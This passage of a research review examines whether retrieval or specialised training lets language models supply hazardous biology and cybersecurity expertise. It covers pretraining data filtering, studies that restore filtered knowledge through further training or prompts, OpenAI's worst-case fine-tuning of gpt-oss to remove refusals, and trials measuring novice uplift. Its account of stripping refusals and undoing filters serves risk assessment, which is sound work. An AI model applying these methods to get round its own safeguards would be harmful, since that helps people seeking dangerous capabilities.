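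The models should write their own search queries in one test and use the same fixed queries in another. If the specialised model's lead shrank with fixed queries, part of its advantage would come from writing better queries. The researcher should report separate results for vulnerabilities recorded before and after the training text was collected, because training can't supply facts that didn't yet exist. Comparing the specialised model with a recent general model that has the same search tools would show whether specialising an older one was worthwhile.

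Testing practical ability would require running the same models as agents on competition challenges. Each model would need several attempts at every challenge, because the changes Shao and colleagues measured were only two to four challenges out of 200.

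## Tests on models trained without hazardous biology

The medical and security experiments all tested harmless knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing hazardous knowledge directly. They removed most text about biology related to biological threats from the training data, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to restore the knowledge in two ways. After further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models still knew less than an unfiltered one. With the right abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

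O'Brien and colleagues built models that differ only in which documents they trained on, whereas most studies add specialist knowledge to a general model. The filtered models can stand in for a base model, and the unfiltered model for one with specialist knowledge in its parameters.

### Removing the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included much more scientific writing and question answering. All the models had the same architecture, settings and amount of training, so differences in their scores should come from the missing documents.

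Both filters used a list of about 6,000 specialist terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the web documents and 9% of those in the final phase. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept many of them, so only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. On labelled test documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

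The main test was WMDP-Bio, the hazard proxy described earlier, in two versions. The first keeps the 868 multiple-choice questions that models could not easily guess. The second presents each answer option separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing them. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each option, adjusts for length, and picks the most probable. Blind guessing would score 25% on either version. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, published the closed-book scores on the released model's page, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

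| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to near chance when they could not compare the answer options, and it barely changed their general knowledge. On the multiple-choice version they stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, so either some knowledge survived or they could still rule out unlikely options. Lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores, because when O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same.

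Even the unfiltered model had poor knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, to save computing power for the filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the same 868 questions. Filtering therefore lowered the score by only 8 to 12 points, depending on the version of the test and the filter. The gap to close might have been much larger if the models compared had more knowledge of biology.

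### Giving it back through further training

O'Brien and colleagues further trained the models on 24,453 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as containing proxy knowledge. Each model trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The researchers ran the training four times, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice adjusting only a small added set, and averaged the results.

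These papers suited the test unusually well because WMDP's makers had used some of them to write its questions. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues report that training on them improved every model but left the filtered ones noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia text instead did not raise their scores.

Some of the improvement may not have come from new knowledge. In another experiment, the researchers mixed deliberately false versions of the papers into the training data, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain. The false text often raised the models' scores. It can't have taught them the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Training on the real papers could have had the same side effect. If so, the models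 learned even less biology than their scores suggest.

One likely reason for the weak result is that the papers replaced only a tiny part of what the filter had removed. The filter took out eight percent of the web documents, or about 35 million, which is more than a thousand times the number of papers. Most of those documents probably had little to do with biological threats, but many would have repeated the same background facts in different words. Kandpal and colleagues' work on rare facts suggests that such repetition matters a great deal to whether a model learns a fact.

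### Giving it back through the prompt

A year before these results, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that removing knowledge from a model's parameters would not stop the model from using it. They were writing about unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, which is also the aim of filtering. But language models can also learn from their prompts, so if a user supplies the missing knowledge, the model may behave as though it had been trained on it.

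In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model that knows about cats, size and stripes. The developer can't remove stripes too without damaging what the model knows about zebras. A user can then describe a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model has what it needs to reason about tigers. Hazardous biology similarly depends on ordinary biology, which any useful scientific model has to keep.

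Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Nobody can enforce this filtering on a copy that someone else runs.

The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. It assumes that the user has the missing information and that the model can use it. A definition of a tiger is short, but if the missing knowledge is spread over many documents or has never been written down, the user may not be able to supply it and the model may not be able to put it together.

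O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could use the information when given it directly. They took 1,000 abstracts from the collection of papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, write a multiple-choice question about each. The models answered each question once closed-book and once with the abstract in the prompt.

The filtered model scored close to chance when tested closed-book. With the abstract, it scored much higher, almost matching the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may need both knowledge in the parameters and text in the prompt. Added defences that disrupt a model's handling of hazardous topics also reduced its use of supplied text, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

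Both models had the same abstract in the prompt, but only one had learned the background in training, so the small remaining difference between them roughly measures what that training adds under oracle retrieval. Full pretraining on the removed documents should teach more than a short run of further training on papers, yet it added little here. This is the best evidence on a hazard proxy that retrieval can replace knowledge in the parameters, but it covers only questions that a single abstract answers.

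### Why the test flatters retrieval

The open-book condition involved no search, and O'Brien and colleagues compare it to retrieval that works perfectly, without irrelevant or conflicting passages. In the accuracy formula given earlier, r is then 1 and the closed-book accuracy, p, drops out, so the test measures only how well a model reads.

With ordinary search, the unfiltered model would regain some of its advantage. It led the weakly filtered model by 9 points closed-book on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio. If search found the right document 60% of the time and both models read equally well, the lead would be about 3.6 points. An unfiltered model that knew more hazardous biology would keep a larger lead. Failed searches can also add misleading text, which a model without background knowledge may be worse at ignoring.

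*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) also suggests that the content of supplied documents matters a great deal. It measures how often ordinary, unfiltered models give harmful answers with different kinds of documents in the prompt. Every model gave harmful answers most often when one document contained the answer. When none did, the effect varied between models, and irrelevant documents led to the safest behaviour overall. These scores reflect a model's willingness to answer as well as its ability, so they support the point about search only indirectly.

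The questions also favoured retrieval, though it is hard to know by how much. O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. But in their published instructions, they asked the question-writing model for challenging questions that need deep understanding and solid background knowledge, with the answer contained in the text. If the model followed those instructions, some questions may have been far from trivial even with the abstract, which could also explain why the unfiltered model kept a small lead.

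Either way, every answer was in a passage a few sentences long, and the models only had to choose between four options. A model can sometimes do that by matching words in the abstract to words in an option. The test did not require them to combine several papers, notice that a source was wrong, or work out what to look up. On *MedMeta*, which did require combining papers, models with medical training may still have scored slightly higher under oracle retrieval.

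The further training by O'Brien and colleagues was much weaker than it could have been. Kassianik and colleagues used about 17 times as many tokens, 5.1 billion, to adapt Llama to security. O'Brien and colleagues also trained on the papers as written, which worked far worse in Yang and colleagues' experiments than training on many restatements of the same material. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed that a short training run on unaltered papers was not enough to undo the filter. They describe their result as resistance, and don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

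The models' size could bias the comparison in either direction. They had no instruction tuning, often repeated themselves and did not follow instructions, so a better model would probably use a supplied abstract more effectively. It might also learn more from each paper during training. No published study appears to have repeated both halves of the experiment on a larger filtered model, so nobody knows which effect is stronger.

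The open-book score is also weak evidence of how much the model helps a person. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right document with a search tool could read it without the model. A filtered model that answers correctly from an abstract has shown that it can understand the text, which may help someone a lot if they can't follow the abstract themselves, but hardly at all if they can.

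### Later filtered models

Later studies of smaller models have also found that filtering removes knowledge. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* notes that a separate filtering study by Anthropic reached similar results. The later studies differ on how quickly further training can undo the effect.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside documents. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Removing only medical words and phrases reduced the equivalent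 computing power to less than one seven-thousandth.

Such thorough filtering might also weaken retrieval, because a model that has hardly seen a field's vocabulary may struggle to read an abstract written in it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could produce medical terms when a question contained them, but almost always used them wrongly. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents but left plenty of general biology, and their models read the abstracts well. Rathi and Radford tested their models without supplied documents, so it is unclear whether removing individual words would make supplied text less useful, or how much a glossary in the prompt would help.

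*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi also filtered medical documents out of the training data, for models of up to about one billion parameters, and then trained the models on biomedical papers from PubMed. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of 16 of the papers O'Brien and colleagues used, to predict PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study had not caught up after 305 million tokens.

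The two studies measured different things, which probably explains why their results differed. Glarou and Jaggi counted how much training a model needed before it could predict unseen papers as well as the unfiltered model. Much of that skill is knowing how papers are written, including which words occur together and what a results section looks like, and a model can learn this from a few examples. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, and a handful of papers can't teach many of those. This explanation isn't proven, because the studies also differed in subject and model size. An assessor who judged by text prediction alone whether a model had regained its expertise could badly overestimate how much it had learned.

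Glarou and Jaggi also tried occasionally adjusting models' parameters during pretraining to make medical text less probable. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the number used in its pretraining.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They trained versions of up to three billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and the effects of mutations in them, and the loss grew with model size. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 in computing for the largest model.

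Maiwald and colleagues put back the same kind of data they had removed and measured performance on it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues put back a small sample of papers and tested facts. Maiwald and colleagues say the O'Brien study showed that recovering the lost performance took up to 305 million tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models were still behind at that point. The number of tokens those models would need is unknown and could be considerably larger.

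The protein results also show a limit to how far retrieval can replace training. A user can paste an abstract into a language model's prompt, but a protein model of this kind takes sequences as input and can't process a paper, so further training is the more direct way to give it missing knowledge. An assessor who tested such a model only as released would miss what a modest amount of training could restore, even if they added document search.

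## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters. Before the release, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The biology version improved substantially on many tests, mainly because it no longer refused requests and could browse the web. The cybersecurity version barely improved, and browsing hardly helped it.

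OpenAI's tests show what a well-funded team gained from reinforcement learning on a model that could already search. They included no continued pretraining, so they can't directly show what it would add.

### Training with a browser

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who has technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

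During the biology training, the model answered questions by alternating between reasoning, searching the web and reading what it found. The original gpt-oss could already use a browser, but Wallace and colleagues trained it to browse better because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. The training data combined published and internal question sets with exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It included the biology questions from WMDP, so a WMDP-Bio score for this version would be a poor measure of its expertise.

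Unlike continued pretraining on biology papers, this training mostly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows or can find. The assumed budget would easily have covered continued pretraining too, so cost doesn't explain the choice. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens took 2.1 million hours of processor time. At the same speed, training on 5.1 billion tokens, the size of Foundation-Sec's corpus, would take fewer than 11,000 hours.

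### Where the biology gains came from

OpenAI compared the models with human experts on four main biology tests. The results below cover gpt-oss and o3, OpenAI's strongest closed reasoning model at the time.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on sensitive topics | About 20% | Trained gpt-oss above the experts |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | All between the two expert scores |
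| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding the error in a published protocol | 42% (median) | All below the median expert |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below the expert score |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing questions. Refusals mattered most on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. A higher score after training therefore shows mainly that the model had become willing to use knowledge it already had. Refusals were rare on the other three tests, which ask harmless questions.

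If most of the gain came from willingness and browsing, training on the biology questions added less. That would fit the pattern in other studies, where retrieval supplied much of what specialised training would have. But the training also gave the model practice at searching, so part of the gain attributed to browsing may have come from better queries and better reading. In the accuracy formula given earlier, this would mean that training raised r or u.

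SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests on practical virology, molecular biology, work with human pathogens, and rare expert knowledge. On average, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3. It also beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with and without browsing. Its lead over R1 with browsing was about 3 to 5 points.

In the comparison with browsing, both models could search, but only gpt-oss had specialised training. Its lead over R1 includes any remaining gain from that training, but also any advantage gpt-oss had beforehand, because the two are different models. OpenAI says that the browsing set-up for R1 introduced some uncertainty. If the set-up limited R1's performance, a better one would shrink the lead.

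Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the tests. OpenAI found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss on biology, except on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead. OpenAI had not given the two models extra training or the same tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. It also understates what a determined user could have done with Kimi K2.

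OpenAI concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, its threshold for needing stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement, made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. It considered the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

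### Whether more biology text would help

Wallace and colleagues also drew a tentative conclusion about continued pretraining by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but it had not made the same cut for o4-mini. If the missing text mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general ability would suggest.

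Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini in the same way not to refuse requests, and gpt-oss then did about as well on biology as o4-mini. They suggest that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from further pretraining on biology text.

The evidence for this is weak, because halving a dataset removes few facts completely. In Kandpal and colleagues' study, BLOOM gained about three points on trivia for each doubling of the documents that mentioned a fact, so halving them might lower its score by about as much. A loss that small could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways.

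The comparison is even less informative about the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI didn't reduce the amount of general biology in o4-mini's data, but they don't say that it skipped the filter. If OpenAI filtered both models' data, neither model had seen much of the hazardous material, so their similar scores can't show what restoring it would do.

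OpenAI's researchers are more cautious in their list of limitations. They write that many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge of the world, not only on reasoning, so restoring the filtered documents through further pretraining might add something that reinforcement learning had not. This is consistent with the earlier inference, because additional general biology text could add almost nothing to a model that has already seen plenty of it, while specialist documents it hasn't seen could still help. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models improved after training on relevant papers, though they did not catch up with unfiltered models.

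The training method also matters. OpenAI's comparison of two finished models can't rule out gains like those Han and colleagues got from synthetic text. A direct test would train a third version of gpt-oss on a large biology corpus, give it the same reinforcement learning and browser as the existing biology version, and compare the two. Harmless biology text would be enough to show whether the extra training had any effect.

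METR pointed to another gap. A biology company might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which other people could then modify further. OpenAI's instructions excluded this case from METR's review. Someone modifying the company's model would need far less money and skill than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

### Protocols that aren't online

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test models on problems that depend on tacit knowledge. Scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience wrote protocols that they had used and that did not exist online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. For each protocol, they wrote three questions that introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. The model had to work out what had gone wrong.

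Fifty-two protocols remained after checking. Twelve other experts answered one question about each protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. No model reached the experts' 80th percentile score of 36.4%, though o3 came closest.

A search can't find the protocol itself, but it can find general information about the techniques involved, and a model can reason from other procedures it has read about. The test therefore measures how well a model can apply written knowledge to an unfamiliar case, which is much of what a person with an unpublished method would want from the model.

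The experts' low scores make the result harder to interpret. Most of these scientists answered fewer than four in ten questions correctly, perhaps because tacit knowledge is specific to people who have worked with a particular procedure. A model that scores below the 36.4% threshold may still do better than many trained scientists. The test is also so small that a score near the threshold has a margin of error of about 13 points, so OpenAI would have trouble telling a model slightly below it from one slightly above.

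The original gpt-oss and the biology version both did significantly better than the other open models on this test. Since the original led too, biology training can't be the main reason. General reasoning ability is more likely, though differences in tools may have contributed.

Models did better on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, where all of them beat the 80th-percentile expert. The list of possible answers may have helped them. Wallace and colleagues also ran the model many times on each question and took its most common answer, but this did not improve the score.

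On ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocked websites that might have contained the original protocols. This stopped the models from looking up the answers, but it also removed help that a real user would have, since someone following a published method can compare each step with the original. ProtocolQA therefore probably understates the value of search for published procedures. TroubleshootingBench is closer to the situation of someone whose procedure is not online.

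All of these are written tests, and in each question an expert has already noticed and described the important symptoms. At a bench, a novice might overlook a symptom or describe it wrongly, and neither giving the model search nor training it further would correct that.

### Why browsing didn't help in security

For the security version, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a browser and a computer for running security software. They blocked websites that contained solutions. The model's score on professional-level challenges it had not trained on rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's.

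Removing refusals and browsing the web, which had helped most in biology, made little difference on the security tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so it had no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. These figures are approximate because a language model judged them from records of the attempts, but the difference from biology is large.

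The kind of task explains the difference better than the subject does. Biology questions often depend on a fact or method that some web page describes. A capture-the-flag challenge is usually a custom puzzle, and once the published solutions are unavailable, no single page contains the answer. Security tasks that involve only looking things up, such as Cheng and colleagues' catalogue-linking tasks, behave more like the biology questions.

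The 4% figure may also be too low for some real attacks, because someone attacking a known flaw could read public analyses of it, which resemble the solution pages that Wallace and colleagues blocked. Their set-up is more realistic for a flaw that nobody has documented.

In most of its failures, the model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, guessed before it had finished, or abandoned a promising approach too soon. These failures had little to do with security knowledge, so security documents can't fix them, and continued pretraining on the same documents probably couldn't either.

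OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the score, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

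Training can improve a model's performance on security tasks more than these results show. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on tasks that use tools, and Wallace and colleagues call their own training data small and incomplete. *CyberFactory* reports a much larger gain, though on a different model and test, which suggests that an assessor who relied on OpenAI's attempt to estimate the largest possible gain would have greatly underestimated it.

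### Open models in 2026

By mid-2026, newer open models had gone well beyond what gpt-oss could do in cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, averaged step 11, and the best closed US models averaged step 28.5.

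In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of OpenAI's five network exercises, even with hints. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the exercises differ and the newer network had no defenders. But the two institutes did no specialised training on Kimi K3 before testing it, so a year of general progress seems to have added more than OpenAI's security training did. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute also found that the gap between open and closed models in security had narrowed that year.

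Official testing of biology was more limited. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer could therefore score as highly as a correct one. CAISI tested only the unmodified model with its own safeguards in place, although it notes that anyone who runs the model can bypass those safeguards. The results therefore don't establish how much expertise someone could get from the model.

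Open models score close to closed ones on independent tests of harmless biology. Edison Scientific runs BixBench3, in which agents repeat data analyses from published studies. By October 2026, the open model Kimi K3 had scored 0.470, against 0.480 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.523 for the best model. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, Kimi K3 scored 72.6% and the best model 81.1%. Neither leaderboard shows how much search contributed to the scores.

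The closed models that OpenAI used for comparison in 2025 are also out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 current versions of the four tests it had used for gpt-oss. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert except one, who answered only two questions on one of the tests. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on the test of rare expert knowledge, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and security, whereas o3 was below High in both.

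Kimi K3 nearly tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on BixBench3, so it isn't safe to assume that a 2026 open model falls short of experts because gpt-oss did. The result doesn't show that Kimi K3 has the same hazardous knowledge as GPT-5.6 Sol, since analysing data from a harmless study requires different skills. Repeating OpenAI's biology tests on Kimi K3, with refusals removed and a good browser, would be a better guide to its abilities than extrapolating from gpt-oss.

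Such a test would also need tasks with several steps, because an agent that answers questions well can't necessarily carry out the work. RAND, a US research organisation, designed tests of whether agents can choose and operate AI tools made for biologists. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), a science blog, describes results from tests of this kind. Many models chose the right tool about 80% of the time when the question stated what the tool should do, but accuracy fell when the same choice came up within a realistic workflow. When agents failed to operate a tool, it was usually because they mishandled data or made a mistake in a step they had to manage alone, not because they lacked knowledge. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, and on one task it sometimes worsened results.

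## Studies of people working with models and with search

In trials of written biology tasks, novices did far better with models than with the internet alone. In laboratory work, the difference was small and may have been due to chance. No published trial appears to have compared people using a specialised model with people using its base model and a search tool, so nobody knows how much of the specialised model's remaining advantage carries over to its users.

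### The objection that people can already search

Anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model. A critic can therefore argue that retrieval gives people nothing new, and that continued pretraining doesn't either, since someone has to collect the documents first. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) frames the question as one of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as the internet.

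The objection holds when a document states the answer and the person can find and follow it. It is weaker when they don't know what to search for, can't understand a technical paper, or have to combine information from several.

Early studies didn't settle whether models help people more than internet search alone. Peppin and colleagues compared four of them. The only one without an internet-only group reported that models could widen access to dangerous biology. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's study of 100 both included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from models. Anthropic reported minor uplift from Claude 3, but gave too little detail to tell whether it was statistically significant. These studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, and they were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

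The missing comparison also caused a dispute about open-weight models. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) argued that future open models would spread dangerous biological capabilities. As part of the study, they fine-tuned a model on specialist papers. They later clarified that this had not appreciably added to what the unmodified model already knew, though they had expected a substantial improvement.

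Their finding fits the small gains other researchers got from plain training on documents. But it rests on comparing how much information two versions of a 2023 model revealed, without a controlled test of people. It also doesn't show what training would add to retrieval.

Critics objected that without an internet-only group, the study couldn't support its main claim. They also thought that fine-tuning a model on specialist papers was harder than searching for the information and asking biologists. One of the authors agreed that the study didn't establish whether the open models of the time were worse than internet search, and that a control group could be useful. But he or she defended testing fine-tuning, saying that a determined person might well prefer a model's summary and synthesis to working through the literature from scratch. The authors revised the paper to make clear that future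 models worried them more.

The critics were right about the evidence. The author's defence depends on whether people do better with a model's reading of the literature than with their own, which a trial can test.

### Novices on written biology tasks

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, ran such a trial with SecureBio and university researchers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks.

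Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on longer coding and problem-solving tasks, each in only one condition. Most written questions had a 90-minute limit, and the longest task allowed 13 hours. In the internet-only condition, participants had to avoid AI summaries in search results. In the other, they could use several leading models from mid-2025, including one that searched the web and wrote research reports.

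Novices with models did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on a test of virology troubleshooting, and 41.3% against 10.4% on a test about working with human pathogens. Both tests are hard to guess on because an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list.

The headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Estimated accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so there is little doubt that the models helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

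Novices with models also outscored experts, who could use the internet but not models, on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the three tests for which Zhang and colleagues give exact scores.

The models often did better without the novices.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
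|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, practical research questions | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 27.8% | 10.7% (average model), 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored about half as high as the models alone. The novices may have asked poor questions, rejected correct answers, or been unable to choose between models that disagreed. About 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

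On Humanity's Last Exam, people appeared to add a lot to the models' performance, but this is weak evidence that novices improve on models. The trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, each answered by one person. Some participants found the exam's questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

A model's own score can therefore predict poorly what a novice will achieve with it. If people lost half of a specialised model's advantage in the same way, a remaining gain of ten points would raise their scores by only five points.

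### Expert-level advice without much uplift

A larger study, led by Amazon researchers, found that good advice from a model did not reliably produce better plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with a little relevant education. Participants wrote plans for fictional scenarios about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group worked with an unreleased model from the start, another had only internet search, and a third used internet search first and revised its plans with the model.

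The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, but neither field met the study's criteria for material uplift. Of the four fields, only the radiological one did, and biology showed the least uplift. The criteria required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range in both new and revised plans, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' estimates of whether they would have worked.

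### Trials in the laboratory

Practical work is a harder test of whether people can use what a model knows. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Four of the five people with a model and the internet succeeded within two attempts, as did three of the five with only the internet. One person's result could have erased the difference, and experts helped participants who got stuck.

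Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Graders didn't know which group a sample came from.

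The main measure was success at three core tasks related to making a virus, for which the trial used a harmless one. Active Site gives the results for each task in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
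| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models, so the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined results across tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Models probably gave a modest benefit, but one as large as that seen on written questions is unlikely.

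Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected the models to raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%. A large uplift in such a trial needn't mean an equally large rise in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

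### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do a task teaches things that a model's text doesn't. But people can also find videos by searching. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience in the laboratory for security.

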